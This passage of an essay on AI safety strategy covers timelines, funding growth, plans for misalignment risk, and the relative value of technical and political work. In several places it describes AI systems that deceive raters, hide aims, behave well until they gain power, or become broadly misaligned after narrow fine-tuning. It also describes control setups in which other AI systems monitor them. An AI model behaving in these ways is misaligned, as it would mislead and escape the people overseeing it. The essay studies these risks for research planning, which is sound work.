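| **Early against late, with growth** | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

The bottom rows combine different people's most extreme answers, so perhaps nobody held either view. But they show that the question remains largely open despite the medians. With the lowest estimates, an hour on late AI is worth eight hours on early AI, and with the highest, an hour on early AI is worth 153 on late AI. Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the result, and drew only the weak conclusion that people should probably put more effort into the early case than they were.

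Uncertainty about *r* somewhat strengthens the case for early work. Suppose the early problem is equally likely to receive 100 units of work or 1,000. An extra unit is worth 0.01 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, an average of 0.0055. This is three times the value calculated from the average total of 550 units, which is 1/550, or about 0.0018. Using the average total gives too low a value because extra work does the most good in futures where others do very little.

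A more serious doubt is whether returns to work are logarithmic at all. The Global Priorities Project post that explains this assumption also describes a task with two parts, one of unknown difficulty and the other requiring 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. Nobody can finish such a task with fewer than 1,000 units, so the first 500 achieve nothing unless at least 500 more follow. If alignment is like that, and early AI leaves time for only 600 units, an extra hour on the early problem is wasted and should go to the late problem instead. The S-curve that Rozendal and colleagues drew for research fields also conflicts with the logarithmic assumption in its early part, where returns are still rising. The case for early work is therefore strongest if a partial effort has a real chance of being enough.

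### What has changed since 2015

"Soon" meant by 2035, which is now nine years away. In March 2026, Ord published a forecast for transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The term is loosely defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five.

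A straight line between those two points gives a chance of about 37% by 2035. If about another 45% falls between 2035 and 2085, p(S)/p(L) is about 0.8, nearly four times the median estimate of 2015. Other forecasters would put the ratio higher. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 63% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of the next American presidential term, in January 2033. That leaves at most 37% for later dates, so the ratio is at least 1.7, which was the highest estimate anyone gave in 2015. Preparing for the early case was once a hedge against something unlikely, but many forecasters now consider that case about as likely as the late one.

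Relevance has probably moved in the same direction. In 2015 nobody knew what kind of system would bring the danger, so work aimed at AI that might arrive soon was nearly as speculative as work aimed at AI that might arrive much later. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, it will probably be developed from models that researchers can experiment on today. Work aimed at AI arriving in 2045 is still speculative for the same reason as before. Ord points out that nine years before his essay, neither large language models nor the transformer, the network design behind them, existed. He expects the core technology to change a good deal again by 2035.

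The amount of work has changed most. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending by organisations explicitly working on risk from superintelligence at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Spending reached $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical team, with seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers.

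By September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These numbers include only staff at organisations known for safety work, so they leave out many academics who do similar research without calling it safety. Technical safety also includes work outside alignment, such as preventing misuse and testing models for dangerous abilities.

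Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The funder expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about 300 times what the whole field spent in 2015. The thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025, though the list double-counts some money that passes between funders. Much of this pays for policy and training. Funds reserved for alignment research are smaller. The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute set up in 2025, has £27 million and has announced its first 60 grants.

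On the logarithmic assumption, an extra hour on the early problem is therefore worth much less in absolute terms than anyone in 2015 would have thought, because *r(S)* will be far larger than they expected. Whether it is also worth less than they thought relative to an hour on the late problem depends on how much the field keeps growing. If growth continues, the late problem will receive far more work than the early one.

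A cut-off at 2035 is also too coarse for decisions in 2026, so this calculation uses closer dates. The early case is AI within five years, and the late case is AI in five to twelve years. Ord's forecast gives them probabilities of 20% and 30%, a ratio of 0.67. Suppose the field has done 500 units of work so far, will do 100 in the coming year, and grows by 20% a year. The total will be about 1,240 units after five years and about 4,460 after twelve, or 3.6 times as much. Even if work done now is equally relevant to both cases, an hour on the early case is worth 0.67 × 3.6, or about 2.4 hours on the late one. At 10% growth the answer is about 1.6, and at 40% it is about 6. The reason to work on the early case is therefore stronger if people expect the field to grow faster.

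The growth model gives a less clear answer. In 2015 the estimators thought the late problem had received three times as much work as the early one. That has probably reversed, because so much safety research now studies current models. If h(L)/h(S) has fallen to 0.5 and the ratio of probabilities, with the original dates, is 0.8, an hour on the early problem is worth 0.4 hours on the late one. The case for Cotton-Barratt's advice therefore weakens as more people follow it. Ord has a similar worry. He thinks the people already working professionally on AI risk are hedging strongly against early AI and may even be betting on it.

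Some kinds of growth also take time, however much money is available. Coefficient Giving thinks resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years, because organisations need months or years to hire people and make plans. A recruitment notice for its AI teams, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, with very few people able to find and vet the projects. Training programmes also produce many promising junior researchers, but organisations lack experienced ones to supervise them, and becoming experienced takes years of doing research. Ord wrote about serial depth in chains of discoveries, but careers have it too, which is a reason for more people to start direct work now even if their first results matter little.

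### Was the 2014 advice right?

In 2026 a curator of the Effective Altruism Forum brought Ord's 2014 essay, which he had also posted there, back to the front page. The curator asked whether the movement had divided its effort correctly since 2014, or should have put more into funding, power, general expertise and the size and cohesion of the community. One commenter was reluctant to be very confident, because that would mean questioning a marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power to deal with big problems. They also thought it had several times drained people and money from efforts that were producing good growth. Another would have put more into community growth, on the model of the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third gave the reason that people who expect AI to arrive soon dominate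 the discussion more than their arguments deserve.

The replies are too few and too brief to settle the question, but later events give Ord some support. In 2014, as AI Impacts describes it, MIRI was following a focused technical agenda that gave little attention to deep learning, the method behind every leading system today. A researcher who joined that programme risked the kind of loss Ord had described. Someone who spent the same years earning money, or persuading machine learning researchers to take AI risk seriously, would have had something to contribute whichever method succeeded.

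The record also supports the exceptions Ord made, perhaps more strongly than he expected. By early 2017 several key researchers had moved from MIRI and other non-profit or academic groups to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where some of the first company safety teams were forming. A round of grants from the Future of Life Institute had started many small technical projects, and AI Impacts expected the people trained on them to become available to larger centres. Early direct work therefore supplied some of the trained people needed for later growth, whether or not its results proved useful. It is much harder to tell how much of that growth deliberate movement building caused, because rapid progress in AI would have drawn in researchers and donors anyway, and nobody has a good estimate of how many.

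Even if Ord's advice was right for 2014, it needs adjusting now. He recommended a shift towards direction and growth "over the next decade", which ended in 2024. By his timetable, specific research should have been taking a larger share of effort since then.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in a 2026 essay that well-informed people disagree so much about AI timelines that everyone should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates. Many people seen as believing in short timelines already do this: Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts is 2030, but his 80% interval ends after 2050. Ord considers it irresponsible to pick whichever date in the range is most convenient. He also opposes waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because by then the events will probably be under way and only crude responses will remain. The same objection applies to delaying direct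 work until strategists agree, if they disagree partly about dates.

Ord instead recommends a mixed portfolio. He thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, while people who already work on the risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to have an effect, such as foundational research, completing a PhD, training students and founding a research field. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have any real influence. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

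The same calculation applies to technical research. A four-year theoretical project worth 10 units if finished before transformative AI arrives has an expected value of at least 8 on Ord's forecast, so it is a better choice than a one-year experiment worth 5. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of transformative AI within four years should value the project at 4 and choose the experiment. Ord adds that direct work on safety and governance is worth more if done now, while the field is still small, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

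Cotton-Barratt also favoured separate efforts aimed at different dates, partly because of how people behave when they turn out to be wrong. If there is a 1% chance of early AI, anyone who prepares for it will probably end up looking foolish, so too few people will volunteer to spend twenty years on it. But a large effort that seems to promise AI by a certain date may discredit the whole subject if the date passes without it. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when it was meant as an illustration.

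Forethought also asks how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, since preventing one is worth more if what follows is likely to go well. Its note compares futures in which AI research and development is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In 2027, the world would have had little time to prepare for other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize control. Over a longer period, authoritarian governments may gain more influence over the technology. Two people at Forethought made rough estimates based on these considerations, and both rated the future best with the 2035 date. One rated it 29% better than with 2027, and the other 54%.

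If someone's work could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, it would have to lower the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would have that much more effect in the 2027 case. If so, they should give extra weight to the near dates. Donors probably wouldn't. The 2027 case leaves limited time to start new projects and train the researchers who could put tens of billions of dollars to good use, and in a slower transition donors' money might also pay for AI systems to do research. These comparisons don't account for how likely each date is, so anyone using them still has to multiply by a probability. The two estimators also said they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

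Work that prepares for AI to arrive early can still be useful if it arrives later. Forethought notes that people who do direct work for the near term form a research community that can move on to other problems. But a project that would deliver its first result in 2034 won't help if AI arrives in 2029. The results of near-term work may not last as well as the research community, and Ord is less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to the specifics of today's world. Across his range of dates, a method for finding hidden aims that works on many kinds of network is a better choice than one that depends on the quirks of a single company's current model.

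## Whether every plan needs a technical solution

Some direct work is useful whether powerful AI arrives early or late, and defenders of direct work argue that it also helps whichever strategy is followed. Governments might agree to slow down, one careful company might stay ahead, or everyone might race. If all of these end with very powerful AI, somebody will have to align it, so technical progress should help in each case. Researchers could then start before knowing which strategy will win.

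This argument can fail in three ways. Some plan might succeed without a technical solution. If every plan does need one, today's research might still contribute nothing to it. Even if the research does contribute, something else might be so much scarcer that the next person should work on that instead.

### What each plan requires

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the four plans that Marsh compares and adds a fifth, Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which does technical research on the risk of AI takeover. Each plan needs less political will than the one before and leaves less time for safety work. Plan A allows about ten years, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C two to nine months. Plan D has only a small team with little computing power. Greenblatt estimates that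 the chance of AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes Plan A in detail. The international deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains the order of researchers' work during the extra decade. Each country first needs equipment to check what happens in the other's data centres. Engineers could have this equipment ready in a year or two. In the mid-2030s, developers pause once their systems are about as capable as the best human experts.

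Developers rely on control, which means keeping these AI systems where they can do no serious harm even if they try, so nobody has to assume that the systems are aligned. The systems stay in guarded data centres while AI from other companies monitors them and people investigate anything suspicious. Developers then work to make them trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Finally, researchers and AI systems look for an alignment method that works for superintelligence, and Alexander would let this take until 2100 if necessary.

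The other plans need some of the same results in much less time. The table's entry for Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, and most of the other entries are inferences from the time and staff Greenblatt gives each plan.

| Plan | Technical results it needs | When |
|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | Ways to verify the deal, control of human-level systems, then alignment that holds for superintelligence | Verification at the start, control by the mid-2030s, the rest by about 2040 or later |
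| B: American lead | Similar control and alignment results | Within one to three years |
| C: one company's lead | Alignment good enough to hand further safety work to AI systems | Within two to nine months, so mostly in advance |
| D: a small team | Cheap methods that a few people can apply | In advance |
| E: almost no effort | Demonstrations that persuade people there is a problem | As early as possible |
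| Permanent ban | Ways to detect forbidden training, but no alignment method while the ban holds | From the first day |

A permanent ban is the exception to the necessity argument, because people could achieve it without knowing how to align AI. It would give up the benefits of superintelligent AI, so it belongs with Carlsmith's "costly non-failure". A temporary shutdown only postpones the need for a technical solution. *AI 2040* also describes a Plan S, for "shut it all down", and prefers a version in which development stops for at least three to five years and then slowly resumes.

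A permanent ban also has to hold indefinitely, and Alexander gives several reasons why even a slowdown should aim to finish within a few decades. Arms agreements tend to break down. Inspectors might miss 1.5% of existing chips, which would be enough for a secret project to reach dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so training that now takes a data centre the size of a city may one day take only a university's equipment.

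One of the scenario's authors guesses that an international deal would have a 35–40% chance of dissolving or badly weakening within five years. If the risk stayed at about 37.5% in each five-year period, the deal would have about a 15% chance of lasting twenty years. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that a collapse could be worse than the original race. Computing power and banned software techniques would have accumulated during the slowdown, and a single project might use them to reach superintelligence within a week. Developers would then have to rely on whatever alignment methods already existed. Supporters of a ban therefore have a reason to want some alignment research done in case the deal collapses, though not necessarily to do it themselves.

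The table also shows that how much a technical advance helps depends on which plan wins. A theory of alignment that takes eight years to develop could be very useful under Plan A but would arrive too late for Plan C. A method that triples the cost of running a model might be acceptable under an international deal, but the small team in Plan D couldn't persuade its company to use it. Methods that are cheap and ready early are useful under the most plans.

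Such methods may also matter most where conditions are worst. Under Plan A, AI systems might eventually do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work, so a result from 2026 would add little unless it helped make those systems trustworthy in the first place. Under Plans C and D, there would be little time to discover what was missing. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to improve Plans C and D. Plan A is also unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo about the scenario, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A.

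### Whether today's work reaches the hard part

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for working on aligning what he called prosaic AGI, a system that can do what people do but contains no new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by applying known training methods with more computing power. Christiano gave this a better than 10% chance and thought it should be the largest focus of alignment research. If AGI did arrive this way, building it would not teach anyone much about aligning it, so researchers who waited would face nearly the same problem with less time.

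Christiano also argued that ignorance about future systems can only reduce the productivity of alignment work by a limited amount. Suppose there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different approach to alignment. A researcher who picks one at random is right a quarter of the time, so knowing the design in advance would make the work at most four times as productive. That is a large loss, but much smaller than the loss from doing nothing. Christiano thought even failure could be useful, because strong evidence that nobody can align prosaic AGI would give AI researchers a reason to change direction and governments a reason to coordinate.

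Christiano's guess about the kind of AI to prepare for has held up well, since developers still produce the leading systems by training large networks. But alignment methods developed on today's networks may not keep working on much more capable ones, as Nate Soares of MIRI objected in a 2022 critique of the field's main research proposals.

Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but once people became clever enough, they invented birth control. Soares thinks a well-behaved AI system could similarly end up pursuing something its developers never intended, and that most proposals depend on this not happening.

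One such proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares objects that nobody has explained why truthfulness should survive the turn better than any other aim. As a simpler test, he suggests building a system that reliably turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody would want this result, but diamond is much easier to define than truth. A team that could do it would have shown how to keep a very capable system pursuing a goal that people chose.

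Another proposal is to train a second network to report what the first one knows. Soares compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. A scientist might learn to decode their vision quite well, then find the tools useless when one species invents language and starts doing abstract mathematics. A third idea, splitting AI into many narrow services, seems to him to leave the problem unsolved, because either the services are too weak to matter or one of them contains enough general intelligence to need aligning.

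Soares admitted that he was probably misunderstanding some of these proposals, and in the piece he argued with imaginary versions of real researchers. He still strongly supported more interpretability research, though he expected it to help mainly by strengthening some other plan. He also praised John Wentworth's idea that very different minds may share certain natural concepts, which people could learn to find inside an unfamiliar AI. Soares doubted it would work but thought it was aimed at the right problem.

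The disagreement depends partly on where a system's new abilities come from. If they come from training, each step that makes the system more capable can also correct its aims. Soares expects many of them to come from elsewhere, just as most of what people can now do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Nothing would correct the system's aims during that kind of growth. The comparison with evolution is weaker on another point, which one of Soares's imaginary opponents raises. Developers try to give AI systems particular aims, whereas no one was trying to give people the goal of having children when they evolved. Soares replies that the problem might turn out to be easy, but that somebody still has to solve it.

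This objection is more damaging to some plans than to others. In *AI 2040*, developers pause before superintelligence and rely on control, so a method that works only up to human level is still useful. They would have to recognise the danger in time to stop, but they wouldn't have to know in advance whether Soares is right. Plan C has no long pause, so if Soares is right about the turn, by the time a company racing through it in a few months found out which of its methods fail, it could no longer fix them.

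Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, has a different way of keeping research relevant. In a talk in early 2023, he asked the audience to imagine a company that is about to build transformative AI with existing methods and fears a rival will do so if it holds back. The researcher works out what that company would do by default, then looks for ways it could fail, adds the obvious fixes, and works on what is still missing.

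The default was to train a model on internet text and then on people's ratings of its answers. Shlegeris saw two main ways this could end in disaster. The model might know something about the effects of its actions that the raters don't, and learn to mislead them. Or it might behave well throughout training and do something catastrophic once it had real power. The obvious fixes are to give the raters AI assistants, and to stage situations in which the model wrongly believes it has a chance to seize power. Shlegeris thought companies would use AI assistants whether or not alignment researchers suggested it, just as anyone checking a fact now uses a search engine. Proposing the idea again therefore adds little, and it is much more useful to find out whether the assistants reveal everything the raters need to know.

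This method gives technical researchers a strategy without requiring anyone to agree on one, but its value depends on how accurately they forecast what companies will do. Shlegeris later regretted presenting the plan so calmly. He thought a company that followed it within ten years would run a 10–20% risk of AI takeover, which he called totally unacceptable. He thought people might aim for 1% with better coordination.

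### Preparing for easy and hard cases

If a company can't tell how hard alignment will be, it can prepare for several possibilities at once. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes this as a portfolio covering three cases.

In the optimistic case, existing methods are largely sufficient, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Anthropic's safety research would then matter less for preventing catastrophe, and the company might do more about misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in this case. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable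 than people. Anthropic would then collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that governments and others could stop dangerous development.

Anthropic divided its safety research into methods for making models safer and ways to test whether those methods work. The first kind is most valuable if the problem is fairly easy, and the second matters more the harder the problem is. Technical work can therefore be useful even when no solution exists. Soares makes a similar point about Plan A in comments that Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He doubts that the plan would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

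Anthropic acknowledged that the pessimistic case might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a more specific procedure. They would audit a model several times during training, using many methods at once. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as well as they could why alignment did not seem feasible.

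How much a passed audit means depends on how good the audits are. Suppose that aligned models always pass and that the audits catch 90% of misaligned ones. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, Anthropic would need about two attempts on average, and the model that finally passed would have a 9% chance of being misaligned. If 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model, it would need about seven, and the chance would be 66%. The company could at least tell from the repeated failures that the problem was hard. But if the audits catch only 30% of misaligned models, it would need fewer than two attempts on average even if 95% of attempts produce a misaligned model. The company would see nothing wrong, and the model that passed would have a 93% chance of being misaligned.

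The company's later *Risk Report* applies this kind of reasoning to particular models and estimates what its tests might have missed. In 2023 Anthropic also said it planned to commit to developing models beyond certain capability levels only if they could meet safety standards. It has since retreated from a unilateral commitment to slow or stop. That weakens the 2023 approach in the pessimistic case, where evidence of danger prevents a disaster only if somebody acts on it.

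### Which ingredient is scarcest

A technical solution achieves little if developers don't use it. Suppose the probability of finding a solution is 0.3, the probability that developers adopt it once it exists is 0.2, and success requires both. The probability of success is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Raising the probability of a solution by 0.1 would make it 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, a gain of 0.02. Raising the probability of adoption by 0.1 instead would make it 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a gain of 0.03. An improvement in either probability is multiplied by the other, so work on the lower one does more good if both are equally easy to improve.

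Shlegeris has come to think that getting companies to adopt known measures is the larger obstacle. Five years ago he expected that solving misalignment would require brilliant new insights. Now, he says, "we just really know a list of 40 things" that would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will do. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, quotes him in support of the same conclusion. It cites ratings by SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest overall, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice already used in the industry would score 59%.

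The essay also uses Greenblatt's figures to show how much political will could achieve. Greenblatt originally put the risk of takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84%. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which makes the reduction 58%. Politics alone wouldn't produce this reduction, because an international deal lowers the risk partly by giving people time to do technical work and apply it. The comparison also doesn't show how much one more advocate would move the world from Plan D towards Plan A.

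Political will may be hard to increase. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known forms of persuasion, changed people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that advocates need to repeat their message through many independent people. Its author has an acknowledged interest in that conclusion, since CeSIA does this kind of work. Companies can become more willing to act, as the recent training slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic show, but those slowdowns followed misalignment incidents and were not obviously a result of advocacy.

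Adopting known measures is also different from solving the whole problem. Many of the industry's unused best practices would make the next few models safer, but according to the essay, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably. The bigger gap could be adoption for the systems of 2027 and a technical solution for those that follow.

Some technical work improves both factors. The essay's author shows policymakers an experiment in which AI models behaved harmfully in simulated workplaces, and considers it the best evidence that frontier models could be dangerously misaligned. The author also wants engineers to build a shared library of safety techniques that smaller companies could adopt cheaply. In the example, a project that added five points to each factor would raise the chance of success to 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, a gain of 0.0275. That is almost as much as the gain from adding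 ten points to adoption alone.

Michael Dickens, who writes about where donors can do the most good, concluded in a 2025 review that advocacy was far more neglected than research and got little support from grantmakers. Dickens also points out that alignment would leave other problems unsolved, such as misuse, mass unemployment and the treatment of AI systems that may have experiences. People are unlikely to solve all of these by direct research within ten years, so Dickens prefers measures that help with several at once, and thinks a pause in frontier development would be best.

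Suppose success also requires handling these other problems, and the chance of doing so is 0.5. The starting chance of success falls to 0.03, and raising the chance of an alignment solution by ten percentage points adds only 0.01. A campaign for a pause that raised the chances of adoption and of handling the other problems by ten points each would bring the chance of success to 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054, a gain of 0.024. That gain depends on the campaign having those effects, though, and Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable.

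Multiplying factors also assumes that there is only one way to succeed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises a Google plan because it fails if any one of eight conditions is false. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. The essay recommends plans with alternatives that still work when one part fails. A lasting ban is one such alternative, since it could succeed without a technical solution. Political work that makes both adoption and a ban more likely is therefore worth more than the two-factor example suggests.

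But an average advantage for political work doesn't mean that every technical researcher should switch to it. With the original figures, a point on adoption is worth one and a half times as much as a point on the solution, so a researcher should switch only if they could improve adoption by at least two thirds as much as they could improve the solution. Many experienced researchers probably couldn't, though someone early in their career who enjoys persuading people might. The CeSIA essay's central figure is that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The essay proposes moving that ratio towards one to one or even further, mostly by shifting effort within policy work rather than by drawing people away from technical research.

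Holden Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* uses the same division of labour. It lists alignment research alongside standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. Karnofsky thinks progress on any of the four improves the odds of a good outcome, and that working on them is "about as much of a 'plan' as we need for the time being". People can follow this advice without agreeing on a strategy, but funders still need some estimate of which of the four is scarcest to decide how much to spend on each.

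## What technical work teaches about strategy

Judging which kind of work is scarcest requires some view of how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic also depended on how hard it is, and so does the choice among Greenblatt's plans, because a harder problem needs a longer pause. People can't learn how hard the problem is just by comparing plans. If they can learn it from experiments and theory, then strategists need some direct work done before they can settle on a strategy, and researchers who waited for them to do so would be withholding evidence the strategists need.

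### Measuring the difficulty

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed, with about 60% confidence, that finding out how hard alignment is might matter more in the short term than trying to solve it. The writer measured difficulty as an "alignment tax", which is the number of years humanity would take to build aligned AGI if it built no AGI until it was more than 95% confident of its safety, divided by the number of years AGI will take in the world as it is. A tax of 1 means safety adds no time, and a tax of 2 means it doubles the wait.

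By the writer's reading, AI researchers who dismiss the problem imply a tax of about 1, and the leading companies imply 1.1 to 1.5. Many people at organisations like MIRI think a tax of 2 or more is quite likely and that it could be far higher. These sound like small differences, but they lead to different plans. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in five years:

| Alignment tax | Extra time needed | Which of Greenblatt's plans allows that much |
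|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 months | Plan C, one company's lead |
| 1.5 | 2.5 years | Plan B, an American lead |
| 3 | 10 years | Plan A, an international slowdown |
| 5 | 20 years | None of them |

The match is rough because the plans also differ in how many people and how much computing power go to safety. But when two people argue about whether to seek a treaty, their underlying disagreement may be about a number in the first column.

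The writer described much of the uncertainty about this number as Knightian, an economist's term for uncertainty where people have no reliable basis for assigning probabilities. Each camp reasons from its own picture of how AI will develop, drawing for instance on an analogy with human evolution, and has little direct evidence for that picture.

The writer's main claim was that it may be much easier to discover that alignment is hard than to solve it. If the problem is extremely hard, researchers may find it easier to prove that an approach can't work or to produce a clear example of failure. Most existing research helps show how hard alignment is only indirectly. To study the difficulty directly, researchers would turn each camp's intuitions into predictions about systems less capable than people, then test them. Someone who believes in Soares's sharp left turn, for example, could try to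 build a small model whose alignment breaks down when its abilities suddenly broaden.

Knowing how hard alignment is would change what governments should do. If everyone knew that alignment was more than 95% likely to succeed, the case for continuing to build AI would be strong, given the other dangers of this century. If everyone knew that it was out of reach for fifty years, measures that merely delay AGI would waste political effort, and governments would have to aim for a long halt. The writer considered such a halt too risky to attempt while nobody knows whether it is necessary. The evidence would have to convince rival companies and governments, and each would have to know that the others were convinced, or they would keep racing. On this view, if alignment is hard and time is short, researchers can help most by discovering that quickly and persuading everyone else.

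The writer distinguished this from testing whether a particular alignment method works. Methods that rely on human feedback strongly encourage a weak system to behave well, so they may fail only when systems start to become more capable than the humans judging them. A long series of successes before that point would reveal little. The writer hoped that the causes of failure, such as deception or poor behaviour in unfamiliar situations, would show up in small systems even if the failures did not.

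One reader of the post described a simpler approach of solving the easy parts first, moving on to harder ones, and judging the difficulty from the rate of progress. This works if the difficulty rises smoothly and researchers aren't fooling themselves about what they have solved. But one missing piece could block everything, and the reader doubted that getting a language model to say nice things was closely related to keeping its aims stable as it became much more capable.

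### Which experiment to do first

When any part of a project might fail, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever reveals most per hour about whether the project will fail. People who start with the easiest part, as most are tempted to, may later find an obstacle in the hard part that makes everything they have done useless. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because a task can seem hard merely because it takes a long time, even if it is unlikely to fail.

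Suppose a team wants to build a detector for hidden aims in AI models. The team needs a large collection of test models, which will take eight weeks to build and has a 90% chance of succeeding. The detector also depends on a signal that the team has seen in small networks existing in large ones. The team can check this in three weeks on models it already has, and there is a 50% chance that the signal is there. If either part fails, the team will drop the project.

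If it builds the collection first, the expected time is 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 10.7 weeks. If it looks for the signal first, the expected time is 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 weeks. In either order, the detector has a 45% chance of working and a successful project takes eleven weeks, so the saving comes entirely from abandoning doomed projects sooner.

In closer cases the best order depends on when a failure becomes visible. Steinhardt compares a half-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a four-hour task that has a 40% chance. If failures appear only at the end of a task, doing the short one first saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes on average, and doing the long one first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18. If a failure can appear at any moment, it is better to start with the task that has the higher failure rate, ln(1/*p*)/*T*, where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the time the task takes. The rates are about 0.21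 an hour for the short task and 0.23 for the long one, so the long one should come first by a small margin.

Researchers can often learn whether a task is feasible without completing it. One of Steinhardt's techniques is to replace a difficult component with a version that cheats, which shows how well the whole system could perform at best. The team with the detector could give a model a hidden aim and tell the auditors what it is. If the auditors can't find any trace of the aim even then, the team is unlikely to build a tool that finds unknown ones.

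Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from one failure. If a project has three interdependent steps and ten ways of doing each, there are 1,000 combinations, too many to try, and a failed experiment may have tested only 0.1% of them. The useful question is why it failed, because a good reason why a whole approach can't work rules out hundreds of combinations at once. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before working this way and then finished a project about every four months, although other changes helped and one person's record is weak evidence.

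If we treat alignment research as a single project, the part most likely to fail is keeping very capable systems aligned. By Steinhardt's rule, researchers should work on that part first, but nobody has such a system to experiment on. They have to use substitutes, and experiments on these are informative only if their results depend on whether alignment is hard. A test that a model would pass in either case is uninformative, even if it is quick to run.

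### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment meet this standard better than most. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further, on a small set of code examples with security flaws. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to code, including questions about power, harm and society.

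*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the work that followed. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving worse answers to broader questions, so a safety test that only counts refusals could miss the problem. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to drop its restrictions. Other researchers then replaced the flawed code with text containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, and found the same broad effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. They could even produce it with a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest trainable additions to a network.

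Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why narrow training damages a model's alignment broadly but unevenly, so that it goes wrong on some questions much more than others. They tried different learning schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. They also recorded the model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow training, and used it to predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The training changed this activity in similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated questions, which helps explain why the effect spreads.

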